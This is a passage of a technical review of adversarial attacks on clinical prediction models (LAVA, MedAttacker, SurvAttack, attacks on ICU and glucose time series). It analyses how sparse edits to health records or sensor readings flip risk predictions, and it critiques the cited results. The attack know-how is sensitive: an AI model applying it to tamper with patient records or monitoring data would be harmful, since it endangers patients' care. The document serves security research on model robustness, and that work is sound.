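An and colleagues use this phrase in their abstract without specifying who or what would do the detecting. Watson and Al Moubayed take it to mean detection by a human expert. An and colleagues are unlikely to have meant an automatic detector. Writing after LAVA appeared, Watson and Al Moubayed state that nobody had yet proposed a method for detecting adversarial examples in health records, and they present theirs as the first that works well on such data. An and colleagues could still have tried a detector made for images, but their abstract mentions no detection experiment, with machines or with doctors. The only result in it is the damage to the target model's performance.

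The claim therefore rests on the design, and even a few changes can be conspicuous, as the missing shortness of breath shows. Automatic detectors can also exploit the way the attack chooses its edits. Because it targets the most influential entries, each edit disturbs the explanation of the model's prediction as much as possible, and a detector can examine that explanation. Watson and Al Moubayed built a detector on this idea, and it performed well above chance at flagging LAVA's records.

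The stopping rule also has to be inferred. "Minimal" suggests that the attack stops as soon as the label flips. It must also stop on many records without flipping the label, because the models that Watson and Al Moubayed attacked with LAVA kept an accuracy above 40 percent. They contrast this result with an attack on chest X-rays that continues until every image is misclassified, which necessarily brings accuracy to zero. LAVA may have a cap on the number of changes, or it may run out of entries worth changing.

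### From 0.5 to 0.08

An and colleagues report that LAVA reduced the AUPR of attention-based target models from 0.5 to 0.08. Their abstract gives this result for records that cover many visits, but doesn't name the disease or the source of the records. Heart failure is a good guess, because their reference list includes three papers on it and Stewart and Sun had both worked on RETAIN, which used records from Sutter Health. Ye and colleagues add that the experiments used ICD codes and covered white-box and gray-box conditions. The 0.08 would be a worst case if it came from the white-box condition, where the attacker has full access to the model, but considerably more alarming if it came from the gray-box condition, where access is partial.

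The figure of 0.08 also gives a clue to how common the outcome was, because AUPR can't fall all the way to zero. If a fraction $\pi$ of patients have the outcome and the model ranks every one of them below every healthy patient, AUPR is still

$$1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \ln(1-\pi),$$

which is about 0.05 when 10 percent of patients have the outcome and 0.14 when 25 percent do. A value of 0.08 is possible only if the share is about 15 percent or less. So the outcome was fairly rare, and the original 0.5 was at least three times what random guessing would have scored. The attacked model, on the other hand, may have been anywhere from somewhat better than guessing to as wrong as a model can be, depending on how rare the outcome was.

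Watson and Al Moubayed mistakenly restate the AUPR result as a fall in accuracy from 50 to 8 percent, which changes the meaning a lot. For a rare outcome, a model with 50 percent accuracy would be much worse than one that classified every patient as healthy. Accuracy of 8 percent would mean that the model misclassified nearly every patient in the test set, which the AUPR doesn't imply.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will develop a disease. Before any attack, the model flags 50 of those 100 and 50 patients who will stay healthy, roughly as expected with an AUPR of 0.5. One possible attack alters only the records of the 100 patients who will develop the disease and pushes their scores below everyone else's. Another alters every record the model had classified correctly and moves each score just across the cut-off.

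| | Before | Sick patients pushed to the bottom | All correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR | about 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| Share of all patients whose label flips | – | 5% | 90% |

AUPR is the same after both attacks, while accuracy is 85 percent after one and zero after the other. There is no way to convert the published AUPR into accuracy, or into a success rate, without knowing whose records LAVA altered and how far the scores moved. (An attack that changed only the sick patients' records and stopped as soon as each label flipped would do less damage to the AUPR in this example, leaving it above 0.15. To get near 0.05, it has to overshoot the cut-off or alter healthy people's records too.)

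### The reruns

Two groups later ran LAVA against RETAIN on other data. Watson and Al Moubayed trained RETAIN to predict death on MIMIC-III, where the attack reduced its accuracy from 81 to 43 percent, and hypertension on Henan-Renmin, a dataset with 110,300 patients, where accuracy fell from 73 to 44 percent. They call these declines similar to the original result, but that comparison relies on the misread AUPR.

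Ye and colleagues ran LAVA's official code on three sets of insurance claims, as a yardstick for their own black-box attack. It flipped 12.34 percent of test patients for heart failure, 10.85 percent for kidney disease and 11.39 percent for dementia. Given the sizes of the test sets, that is about 228, 183 and 163 people. Because they divide successful attacks by the whole test set, their success rate is also the number of percentage points that the model's accuracy loses. This puts all five results on one scale:

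| Rerun | Outcome | Data per patient | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Al Moubayed | Death | MIMIC-III stays | 38 |
| Watson and Al Moubayed | Hypertension | 62 features | 29 |
| Ye and colleagues | Heart failure | 39 visits, 164 codes | 12 |
| Ye and colleagues | Kidney disease | 39 visits, 172 codes | 11 |
| Ye and colleagues | Dementia | 41 visits, 193 codes | 11 |

The attack and the target model are nominally the same in every row, yet the damage differs by a factor of about three.

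The budget is an obvious possible explanation. In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues allowed five changes, confined to at most 20 visits per patient. They don't repeat those limits for the comparison with LAVA, but the figures for their own attack are identical in both places, so the limits presumably applied to LAVA as well. Watson and Al Moubayed don't report how many changes produced their accuracies, and they may have allowed many more. Still, the budget is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When Ye and colleagues tripled the budget for their own attack, on a different target model, its success rate rose by only about a third. The same proportional gain would bring LAVA to roughly 16 percent on heart failure, still far short of 29 or 38 percent.

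Record length probably matters more. Attention weights average 0.025 per visit for a patient with 40 visits, but a patient's only visit gets a weight of 1. If the model in the MIMIC-III rerun treated admissions as visits, most patients had only one, so the attacked visit got all the attention. A similar argument applies to Henan-Renmin, where five changes would be 8 percent of a patient's 62 features, compared with 3 percent of the codes in the average heart failure record.

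The mix of patients could also explain a good deal. In the insurance data, a quarter of the patients had the disease. Healthy patients with scores near zero are hard to flip, so most of LAVA's successes may have been sick patients whom it made look healthy. Ye and colleagues don't report the split. If every flip was of this kind, and the test set had the same mix as the full data, LAVA flipped about 49 percent of the patients with heart failure, 43 percent of those with kidney disease and 46 percent of those with dementia. Watson and Al Moubayed chose hypertension partly because it gave them fairly balanced classes, which leaves more patients that an attack could flip.

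The 81 percent accuracy of LAVA's MIMIC-III model raises a separate doubt. In the version of this data that Razmi and colleagues used, about 9.5 percent of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The lower accuracy suggests either a more balanced sample or a weak model, and a weak model is likely to have many patients close to its cut-off.

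The rules for permissible edits may also have differed. Ye and colleagues let their own attack replace a code only with another from the same category, which usually changes the score less than deleting the code would. They don't state whether they applied the same rule to LAVA. The Henan-Renmin features come from basic examinations and clinical tests, so they are not naturally the binary codes LAVA was made for. Test results must be converted into discrete entries such as "high" or "normal" before LAVA can flip them, and the choice of categories affects how much effect a flip has.

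Ye and colleagues' black-box attack beat LAVA on dementia without using gradients. They suggest that the dementia dataset was too small to train the model well, so LAVA relied on misleading gradients. There is only weak support for this explanation, because the dementia set is not much smaller than the kidney set (9,540 patients versus 11,240), and LAVA did slightly better on dementia than on kidney disease.

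These five results show that LAVA can flip real predictions by a widely studied model on data from more than one source. On long outpatient histories, under a tight budget, it left close to nine in ten patients' labels unchanged. None of the five should be taken as LAVA's overall success rate.

### Does LAVA spread its changes?

The "longitudinal" in LAVA's name describes the data. An and colleagues' abstract lists few changes and a low chance of detection as goals, but not spreading the changes across visits. *SurvAttack* (2024), a later paper on attacking models that predict survival times, describes LAVA as choosing the best feature at a specific visit. By that description, LAVA searches for one good edit at a time and doesn't favor visits it hasn't yet changed.

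Razmi and colleagues cite LAVA in support of measuring the total change to a record. In theory, an attacker with a limit on total change does best by making the most influential edits, which may well be close together in a real history. Razmi and colleagues also observe, in data that covers only single hospital stays, that RETAIN's contributions generally grow as the onset of disease approaches, so edits chosen by influence would tend to fall near the end of the record.

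Changes can still end up at several visits without the attacker intending it. Once the attacker has flipped a binary code, that code can't be changed any further, so the attack moves to the next most influential code, which may be at the same visit or a different one. An edit at one visit can also make an edit at another more worthwhile by shifting attention. Suppose deleting hypertension from the invented patient's October visit lowers that visit's attention from 0.7 to 0.6. March's attention then rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the contribution of hypertension in March rises from 0.36 to 0.48 if nothing else changes.

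Finding altered codes at four or five different visits would therefore be weak evidence that LAVA spreads its changes by design. Five changes placed at random among 20 equally full visits would touch 4.5 different visits on average, and all five would be at different visits 58 percent of the time. A study would have to find that LAVA touches more visits than this, or at least more than a plain saliency attack touches with the same number of edits.

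## Attacks on vital signs and laboratory values: where in time the changes fall

LAVA can only switch a code on or off, but an attacker can change a vital sign or laboratory value by any amount. Sun and colleagues built an attack of this kind for their 19-by-48 intensive-care grids and mapped where its changes fell. They wanted to find the measurements where a small error would most damage a prediction, so that clinicians could take extra care with them.

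### How the attack keeps its changes few

The target model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that at each step keeps part of its running summary and discards the rest. It predicts whether the patient will die in the hospital. Before producing probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label. Let $Z_{\text{old}}$ be the score of the label it gives now and $Z_{\text{new}}$ the score of the label the attacker wants. The attack looks for an altered record $x'$ that minimizes

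$$\max\{Z_{\text{old}}(x') - Z_{\text{new}}(x'),\; 0\} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |x'_{ij} - x_{ij}|.$$

The first part is the current label's margin, which reaches zero when the prediction flips. The second part is the total change multiplied by a weight, $\lambda$.

In each round, the attack moves every entry a little in the direction that reduces the lead, then shrinks every change toward zero by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, a change of 0.05 shrinks to 0.03, and a change of 0.01 disappears. Because the shrinking happens in every round, an entry builds up a change only if the model is sensitive enough to it that the moves are larger than the shrinkage. An entry with a tenth of another's influence therefore usually gets no change at all, rather than a tenth as much.

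The rounds stop when the label flips. Sun and colleagues repeat the process with different prices and keep the altered record with the lowest "perturbation distance score",

$$\sqrt{m^2 + 2p^2},$$

where $m$ is the largest change and $p$ is the share of the grid that changed. Three invented candidates show how this works:

| Entries changed | Largest change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
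| 27 (3%) | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 91 (10%) | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The researchers included the factor of 2 because they care more about making few changes than small ones. But in practice the largest change dominates the score. For the middle candidate, the share of changed entries contributes only 7 percent of the sum under the square root. A candidate with a couple of dozen edits can therefore score better than one with fewer edits if its largest change is half the size.

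Few changes are preferable, both because many could write a new illness into the record and because a map that marks the whole grid as sensitive would be useless to a nurse. But changing only a few measurements can make a record look wrong, because some measurements are chemically linked. A carbon dioxide pressure (PaCO2) of 40 mmHg and a bicarbonate level of 24 mmol/L go with a blood pH of 7.40. If an attacker raises PaCO2 to 46 and leaves bicarbonate alone, the pH should be 7.34. PaCO2 and bicarbonate were among the three most susceptible measurements when the attack flipped predictions from survival to death, while pH came twelfth, so such mismatches may be common in the altered records.

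### Flipping half the predictions with 27 entries

The data consisted of 37,559 series, 11.1 percent of them from patients who died. The model, trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.909. It identified 81 percent of the deaths, but only 41 percent of the patients it flagged died.

They then attacked the records of patients whom the model had classified correctly. Changing about 27 of the grid's 912 entries, or 3 percent, each by less than 0.15 of the measurement's range, flipped more than half of the survival predictions to death. This headline result concerns false alarms. Flipping predictions from death to survival, which would hide dying patients from the model, was harder.

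Wang and colleagues found the same asymmetry and attributed it to the rarity of deaths in the data, which makes a model confident when it does predict one. Rarity can't explain the asymmetry in the earlier study, which balanced its training data, and the balancing itself probably caused it. When deaths make up half the training set instead of a ninth, a model well calibrated to that set overestimates everyone's risk, and a patient with a true risk of 11 percent is placed at the cut-off. This makes predictions easier to flip for survivors and harder to flip for patients who die.

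On the scaled grid, a limit of 0.15 of the range can allow an alarming change in one measurement and an unremarkable one in another. Suppose the middle half of all values for creatinine, a kidney marker, runs from 0.7 to 1.5 mg/dL. The outlier rule then rejects anything above 2.7. If the lowest value is 0.1, the range is 2.6 mg/dL and the largest permitted edit is 0.39. Under widely used international criteria, a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is enough to diagnose acute kidney injury, so that edit could create or erase a diagnosis. For sodium, with an assumed range of 127 to 151 mmol/L, the same limit allows a change of 3.6 mmol/L, which might occur within a day in an intensive-care patient on intravenous fluids.

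Rounding would erase many of the smallest edits to creatinine. Sun and colleagues put the average change below 0.02, which for creatinine is about 0.05 mg/dL, but laboratories usually report creatinine in steps of 0.1 mg/dL.

The grid also differs from the record that an attacker would have to edit. Suppose a laboratory measured a patient's sodium four times in 48 hours. The other 44 entries in that row are copies of the patient's average. The attack can alter one of those copies, even though it corresponds to no real measurement. Changing one of the four real results by 0.12 would shift the average by 0.03, and with it all 44 copies. That single edit to the record would change 45 entries in the grid, more than the attack's 27. An attacker editing the record may therefore be unable to produce the sparse changes that the attack makes in the grid.

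### Most changes land in the last hours

Sun and colleagues found that the attack altered recent hours more often than distant ones, both in the individual patients they show and across the whole group. To summarize the group, they give each measurement at each hour a susceptibility score, which is the largest change the attack made there in any patient multiplied by the share of patients in whom it changed that value. If the attack changed sodium at hour 48 in 20 percent of patients, and the largest of those changes was 0.3, the score is 0.06. When the attack flipped the prediction from survival to death, PaCO2, albumin and glucose at the final hour scored highest. Respiratory rate, blood oxygen and sodium tended instead to be more susceptible at earlier hours. The results were similar in all five splits of the data.

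The score is flawed because it rises when a flip requires a bigger change. Summed over all measurements and hours, it is about 5.0 for flips from survival to death and 9.1 for flips from death to survival, even though the latter are harder. A single unusual patient can also set the largest change for an entire cell. The share of patients changed at each hour is better evidence about timing.

In two patients whom the researchers examined closely, raising sodium at hours 38 to 44 pushed the prediction toward survival, but raising it at hour 48 pushed the prediction toward death. If an attacker shifted sodium in the same direction all day, the effects would partly cancel. The best attack here changes direction, which also keeps the sum of the deviations low.

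One explanation for the clustering is that early inputs have less influence on a recurrent network's output. At every step, an LSTM multiplies its running summary by a "forget gate", a set of numbers between 0 and 1. If the gate stays at 0.9, a reading from 10 hours ago keeps 35 percent of its original influence, and one from 47 hours ago keeps 0.7 percent. Gradients for early inputs shrink in the same way. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test in which the important features were at the start of a series, but an LSTM's saliency map marked only the last few steps. Shrinking small changes to zero then concentrates an attack further in the late hours, because early entries with weak gradients never accumulate a change.

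*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) confirms the bias on three artificial datasets whose informative features come early, in the middle or late. Saliency maps from an ordinary LSTM improved as the features moved later. A different training procedure removed the bias, so late clustering isn't inevitable even in an LSTM.

Forgetting is probably only part of the explanation. The grid ends with the patient's latest data, which for someone who died may come shortly before death, and a good doctor would also pay most attention to those hours. *Less is More* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last observations of vital signs can outperform the whole time series at predicting death in the hospital. Another hint is that Razmi and colleagues' attack on RETAIN's explanations also concentrated on the latest hours, even though RETAIN reads backward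 and gives each hour a direct path to the output.

Padding also exaggerates the pattern. The median series lasted 32 hours, so about half the patients had no data in the first 16 columns. If the model skips padded columns, as the masking value suggests, there was nothing to attack in those columns. Comparing only patients with a full 48 hours of data would avoid this problem.

### Could the attack have spread its changes more evenly?

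Most of the perturbation fell in recent hours even though Wang and colleagues penalized the largest change. Their "enhanced" attack adds a term meant to make altered records resemble clean ones, but the term actually penalizes the sum of squared changes from the patient's original record. In the toy model with six visits, limiting that sum made the change at each visit proportional to the visit's influence. If the last hours have most of the influence, the changes should be concentrated there.

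*ICU Deep Learning*, a personal project on GitHub by the user duanegoodner, suggests that the clustering comes largely from the search for small changes. duanegoodner rebuilt the experiment with the same 19 measurements over the first 48 hours after admission to intensive care, but kept searching after the prediction first flipped, looking for smaller or sparser changes that also worked. In the first altered records that succeeded, the changes were fairly evenly distributed over the 48 hours for most measurements, with some increase toward the end. In the best altered records, the changes were heavily concentrated toward the end.

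An attacker can flip a prediction with changes scattered over two days, but must then change more than the minimum. How much more is unclear, because the project's summary reports how often changes occur at each hour but not how large they are. The hourly pattern does weaken the idea that closeness to death alone explains when the changes fall, since the 48-hour window begins at admission and can end long before the patient dies or goes home.

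Such attacks may be better studied as patterns over time than as changes to single cells. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents TSAttack, which uses the temporal structure of the record to choose its changes and then searches for "susceptible temporal patterns". For example, a pattern could show that a prediction is fragile when blood pressure falls for several hours in a row, even if no single reading matters much. TSAttack was tested on MIMIC-III, and the abstract reports better performance in adversarial settings. However, the abstract gives no success rate or count of changes by hour, so it does not show where in time the changes fall.

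### Newer attacks follow the signal

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 don't generally concentrate changes at the end of a series. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) attack models that read electrocardiograms, using one perturbation for all patients, smoothed over time so that it looks less like noise. The perturbation ends up imitating a raised ST segment, the part of each heartbeat that doctors check for signs of a heart attack, and they report 90.2 percent misdiagnosis as a heart attack. The position of the change depends on the structure of a heartbeat, not on how recent that part of the recording is.

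Some general attacks on time series models concentrate their changes in part of the series. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) confines them mainly to the segments that best distinguish one class from another, on the grounds that people notice a change to the whole curve more easily than a local one. This is the opposite of the idea that spreading changes out hides an attack. AAIM, an earlier attack on forecasting models, computes a change for every time step, masks the steps to score their importance, and restores the original values at all but the most important ones.

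Blood glucose forecasting is closer to the intensive-care experiments. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who alters a glucose sensor's readings so that the system recommends too much insulin. The data covers 12 people with type 1 diabetes, with a reading about every five minutes for eight weeks. The attack turned up to 100 percent of normal forecasts into high ones during fasting and 97.9 percent after meals in some patients, but only 67.4 and 44.2 percent in others.

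These edits aren't small, because the altered fasting readings have to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL. A true reading of 90, for example, must rise by at least 35. The attack keeps readings within physiological limits, but this is a much weaker constraint than keeping them close to the original values. Elnawawy and colleagues also calculate a risk for every moment by squaring the shift in the forecast and multiplying the result by a severity weight. The weight is 64 when a dangerously low level looks high, and 2 when a normal one looks low. This risk shows when a successful attack would be most harmful, but not which earlier readings the attacker should alter.

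Continuous monitoring creates another difficulty for attackers. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticizes existing methods for perturbing each input separately, although consecutive inputs should be consistent. If a hospital reruns a 48-hour model every hour, each run reuses 47 of the 48 columns from the previous one. An attacker who gives the same reading one value in the noon run and another in the one o'clock run leaves an inconsistency between them. The influence of a late change also fades over time. With a forget gate of 0.9, about a third of it is left after ten hours. To keep the prediction flipped, the attacker would have to keep altering new readings, and changes that were clustered in each window would end up scattered over the whole stay.

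### From hours to visits

An ordinary LSTM does not account for how much time passes between steps. Forty-seven steps cover two days in intensive care, but almost twelve years for someone who visits a clinic every three months. With the same forget gate of 0.9, the first visit would keep 59 percent of its influence in a history of six visits and 0.4 percent in a history of 54. In the shorter history, forgetting would therefore give an attacker little reason to favor the last visit.

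The medical reasons for late clustering may not apply to long outpatient histories. A low blood pressure from two days ago matters little if the pressure has since recovered, but a diabetes diagnosis from ten years ago still raises a patient's risk of heart failure today. The hourly experiments can't show how these two effects would balance over years of visits.

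## Attacks that only query the model: MedAttacker and SurvAttack

MedAttacker, by Ye and colleagues, alters insurance claims that consist of long series of separate visits. It is a black-box attack that uses the model's predicted probabilities but not its gradients. SurvAttack is a similar attack on models that rank patients by urgency. Both have to find by trial and error what LAVA gets from the model's gradients.

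### How MedAttacker chooses a code

MedAttacker starts with two scores. A visit's contribution is the change in the predicted probability when the attacker adds that visit to the ones before it:

$$\xi_t = F([v_1, \dots, v_t]) - F([v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}])$$

A code's saliency is how much the probability falls when the attacker removes that code from the full record. For an average heart-failure patient, with 39 visits and 164 codes, scoring every visit and code takes about 200 queries.

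For the invented patient, an empty record gives a probability of 0.01, the March visit alone gives 0.10, and both visits give 0.62. (This calculation keeps the $\beta$ vectors fixed. When there is only one visit, RETAIN gives it all the attention.) March therefore contributes 0.09 and October 0.52. MedAttacker picks visits at random in proportion to these contributions, so at first it would pick October about six times in seven. Within October it would pick shortness of breath 57 percent of the time, hypertension 35 percent and cholesterol 8 percent. Because it sometimes tries cholesterol or the March visit, MedAttacker can find combinations that LAVA's loop would miss by always taking the top entry.

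After choosing a position, MedAttacker tries up to ten other codes from the same diagnostic category and keeps the one that changes the predicted probability most. It uses the size of that change as a reward in reinforcement learning, so positions with large rewards are more likely to be chosen in the next attempt. Ye and colleagues don't report how many queries this takes. An attempt that changes five codes needs up to 50 queries, and they set a parameter to 500 without explaining it. If that is the number of attempts, the attack takes up to about 25,000 queries per patient, which the company running the model might well notice.

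The two scores turn out to matter less than the choice of substitute. Ye and colleagues switched off parts of the attack against HiTANet, a network that takes the timing of visits into account, on the heart-failure data:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23.05% |
| All positions equally likely at the start | 22.19% |
| Code chosen without choosing a visit first | 20.83% |
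| Substitute not chosen by its effect | 18.02% |

Starting from the contribution and saliency scores improved the result by less than one percentage point, or about 16 of the 1,848 test patients. The learning loop apparently finds most of the useful positions without these scores.

### Five changes in about 170 codes

In the main experiment, MedAttacker could change five codes and had access to 20 visits per patient. The success rates below are averages over three target models, and the attack fools some of them much more easily than others.

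| | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per patient | 38.74 | 39.09 | 41.05 |
| Codes per visit | 4.24 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Five changes as a share of all codes | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Five changes as a share of codes in 20 visits | 5.9% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| Success, MedAttacker | 11.83% | 14.55% | 15.30% |
| Success, PWWS | 10.52% | 14.33% | 14.91% |
| Success, random changes | 0.99% | 1.25% | 1.21% |

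Random changes flipped the model's prediction for about one patient in a hundred, and MedAttacker flipped it for about twelve times as many. A hospital that tests its model by adding random coding mistakes to the records could therefore conclude that the model is robust when it is still vulnerable to deliberate edits.

Ye and colleagues adapted PWWS, an attack on text classifiers, by treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. It has no learning loop and no special treatment of visits, yet it came within about 24 patients of MedAttacker on heart failure, six on dementia and four on kidney disease. MedAttacker involves chance, and Ye and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the two smaller gaps could easily disappear in another run. Lacking gradients didn't weaken MedAttacker much either, since LAVA, which uses them, beat it on only two of the three diseases.

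### More visits to choose from

The most direct evidence on the value of many visits comes from two further experiments on HiTANet and heart failure:

| Changes allowed | Visits open to the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 23.05% |
| 15 | 20 | 30.52% |
| 5 | 40 | 31.33% |

Letting the attacker change codes in twice as many visits helped slightly more than allowing three times as many changes. The attacker made no more changes with the extra visits but had more codes to choose from, so the experiment doesn't show that attacks work better when the changes are further apart.

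An attacker who can change 20 visits has about 85 codes to choose from and 33 million ways to pick five of them. With 40 visits, the attacker can reach nearly all 164 codes of an average patient and has about 930 million ways to pick five. If the codes' effects followed a bell curve, the best five of 164 would be about 14 percent stronger on average than the best five of 85. This advantage would not depend on where the five codes are in the history, and would hold even if they all belonged to one visit.

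Ye and colleagues don't report how many different visits the successful attacks changed. To measure the value of spreading changes, they would have to hold the number of changes at five and the number of open visits at 40, then compare attacks confined to one visit with attacks that must use five. They also don't specify which 20 visits were open at first. If some of the most recent visits were closed, part of the gain may come from opening those in particular.

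In the version of the paper published in 2022, Ye and colleagues describe the limit as a maximum of 20 visits per patient in the test set, and they leave out the experiments with 15 changes and 40 visits. Based on that description, the model may have read at most 20 visits per patient at first and up to 40 later. If so, its predictions and the number of patients close to the cut-off would have changed before the attack began.

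### Three substitutions in a six-visit history

Ye and colleagues print only one record in full, which has six visits and 23 codes. HiTANet gave this patient a heart failure score of 0.70. Three substitutions lowered the score to 0.33 and flipped the prediction.

| Visit | Original code | Substitute | Other visits that still have the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alcohol abuse | Alcohol dependence, in remission | 3 and 4 |
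| 5 | Low back pain | Neck syndrome | 1 |
| 5 | Chronic airway obstruction | Other chronic bronchitis | None |

Three codes make up 13 percent of this record, about four times their share of an average record. The changes aren't very spread out either. Four visits are untouched, while visit 5 had only two codes and the attack replaced both. Someone checking the record as a whole would find most of it intact, but checking it visit by visit would reveal that visit 5 no longer contains anything the clinic entered.

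The bronchitis code fits the history well, because visit 2 already includes an unspecified bronchitis. The alcohol code fits badly, because the altered record has the patient in remission at visit 2 and abusing alcohol at visits 3 and 4. A doctor wouldn't necessarily suspect tampering, since that could be a relapse or careless coding. But the substitution rule doesn't take visits 3 and 4 into account, because it compares the new code only with the one it replaces.

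Ye and colleagues write that the three original codes are closely related to heart failure. This is reasonable for alcohol abuse and lung disease, but much less so for low back pain. The attack did not change the patient's hypertension code, although hypertension is one of the main risk factors for heart failure.

### SurvAttack and the order of urgency

A survival model predicts how long a patient has until an event, and a hospital can use its predictions to decide who needs attention first. *SurvAttack* reports attacks on four such models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The data came from a university medical center and covered 77,809 patients with five visits each and an average of 66 codes.

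The usual measure of a survival model is concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients that it puts in the right order. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that gets every pair backward scores 0. About 84 percent of the patients were censored, meaning that they had no kidney injury while the hospital was following them but might have had one later. A pair is comparable only if it is clear who had the injury first, so every comparable pair contains at least one patient who had it.

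The attack can remove a code, replace it or add a new one. It tests each possible removal and addition, and ranks them by

$$h = \Delta F \cdot e^{\lambda s}$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in the predicted time, $s$ is the similarity between the altered record and the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity matters. It then goes down the list and keeps the edits that move the prediction the right way. When it reaches a removal, it also tries replacing the code and keeps whichever works better. It stops when the prediction reaches the target, or at the first addition or replacement that would take the similarity below 0.90.

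The designers tested it on 3,549 patients, 565 of whom had the injury. Concordance fell as follows:

| Target model | No attack | Only censored patients altered | Only injured patients altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

(The original table appears to have the N-MTLR and DeepHit columns in the wrong order. The values without an attack and the drop that the paper's text gives for N-MTLR make sense only in the order used here.) *SurvAttack* gives DeepSurv's drop as 63.56 percent, but that is roughly the absolute drop in concordance multiplied by 100. Relative to the original concordance, the drop is 92 percent. Random edits to all patients left concordance between 0.52 and 0.64. An adapted version of PWWS nearly matched SurvAttack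 on every model except N-MTLR, where it lowered concordance only to 0.30.

Altering only the injured patients, 16 percent of the test group, caused most of the drop in concordance. Every comparable pair includes an injured patient, so making these patients look safe affects every pair. The order among the injured patients changed much less. Concordance in that group was only 0.52 to 0.56 before the attack and 0.39 to 0.48 after it. The published procedure may partly explain this. It goes through the injured patients from the shortest true time to the longest and sets each predicted time above the previous one. That would put them in the correct order, so either the description contains a mistake or this step works against the attack.

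A more serious problem is that the procedure has to know who will actually get a kidney injury, and when, to decide whose predicted time to raise. In a working hospital, this is what the model is supposed to predict. The designers suggest that an attacker could rely on a doctor's judgment or on an earlier, accurate prediction. Either would introduce errors, so the near-total reversal is a worst case. Achieving it also requires altering hundreds or thousands of records, while someone who wants to move one patient up the list needs to alter only one or a few.

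### More changes at the last visit, but also more codes

SurvAttack made 63 percent of its additions, 52 percent of its removals and 55 percent of its replacements at the last of the five visits. The other four visits each received between 8 and 13 percent, and the fourth received no more than the first. *SurvAttack* interprets this as evidence that the last visit has the most influence on the models.

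The number of codes at each visit could explain it just as well. In the one patient whose record the paper breaks down, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes and received 7 of the 11 changes:

| | Visits 1 to 4 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original codes | 10 | 34 |
| Changes | 4 | 7 |
| Changes per 100 codes | 40 | 21 |

In this patient, a code in the last visit was less likely to be changed than a code in an earlier visit. The pattern may not hold for the whole group, and the paper doesn't give the average number of codes at each visit, which would be needed to check. Without a rate per code, the 63 percent doesn't show that the attack is more likely to change codes in recent visits.

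### Would a doctor believe the altered record?

Neither the MedAttacker paper nor the SurvAttack paper reports showing altered records to clinicians. Both methods instead rely on rules meant to keep the changes plausible.

The simplest rule limits the number of changes but ignores what the codes mean. *SurvAttack* raises this objection and sets no fixed limit for its own attack. For the patient with 44 codes, the attack removed two, replaced four and added five, which is more edits than MedAttacker's main experiment would have allowed.

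MedAttacker's same-category rule accounts for meaning, but only that of the old and new codes, as the alcohol example shows. Ye and colleagues also worked only with diagnoses. If an attack changed a diagnosis in a full record, the old prescriptions, test results and notes would remain and might contradict the new code.

SurvAttack looks for substitutes among a code's siblings, meaning codes under the same heading in a medical classification, and requires that the sibling appear alongside the original code in at least 75 percent of cases. SurvAttack adds this condition because siblings can exclude each other. For example, patients almost never have both type 1 and type 2 diabetes. The condition makes good sense for additions but is less convincing for replacements, because a natural replacement is often a code that a doctor would write instead of the original, so the two may rarely appear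 together. The paper's example replaces one class of sedative with another, but the co-occurrence figure it gives is for two classes of blood-pressure drug.

The last rule is a similarity threshold of 0.90, which at least takes the whole record into account. A neural network turns the original and altered records into lists of numbers, and the attack compares the lists. The patient with 11 changes scored 0.96. The designers had trained this network to predict survival, so it measures similarity for that task, not similarity as a doctor would see it. They also don't report how similar two unrelated patients are on this scale. If unrelated patients often score 0.85, a threshold of 0.90 isn't strict.

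The codes that passed all of SurvAttack's rules are not reassuring. The diagnosis it added most often was a heart attack, in 12.4 percent of attacks. A real heart attack leaves blood tests, heart tracings, new drugs and usually a hospital stay, and a doctor would expect to find them. Acute myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was also among the five most common additions. Among drugs, the attack added prostaglandins from the group that stimulates the uterus in 6.4 percent of cases, although the patients in the data were 60 years old on average and 52 percent were men. (One drug in that class also treats stomach ulcers, which may account for some of these.)

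However, real records contain many contradictions, and a busy doctor may not question one more. A fair test would ask clinicians to pick out the altered records from a mix that also included untouched records and records with random coding mistakes. If they flagged the random mistakes just as often, the attack would be hard to distinguish from ordinary coding mistakes.

### Other attacks on coded records

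There is little other work to compare these attacks with. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI and found that only 2 percent dealt with predicting disease risk, compared with 41 percent that dealt with diagnosis from images.

One general attack on data made of categories does include health records among its tests, and its success rates are much higher than MedAttacker's. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, attacked an LSTM that predicts heart failure from the diagnosis codes of 7,314 patients with 4 to 200 visits each. The budget was six changes:

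| Attack | Uses gradients | Queries per patient | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
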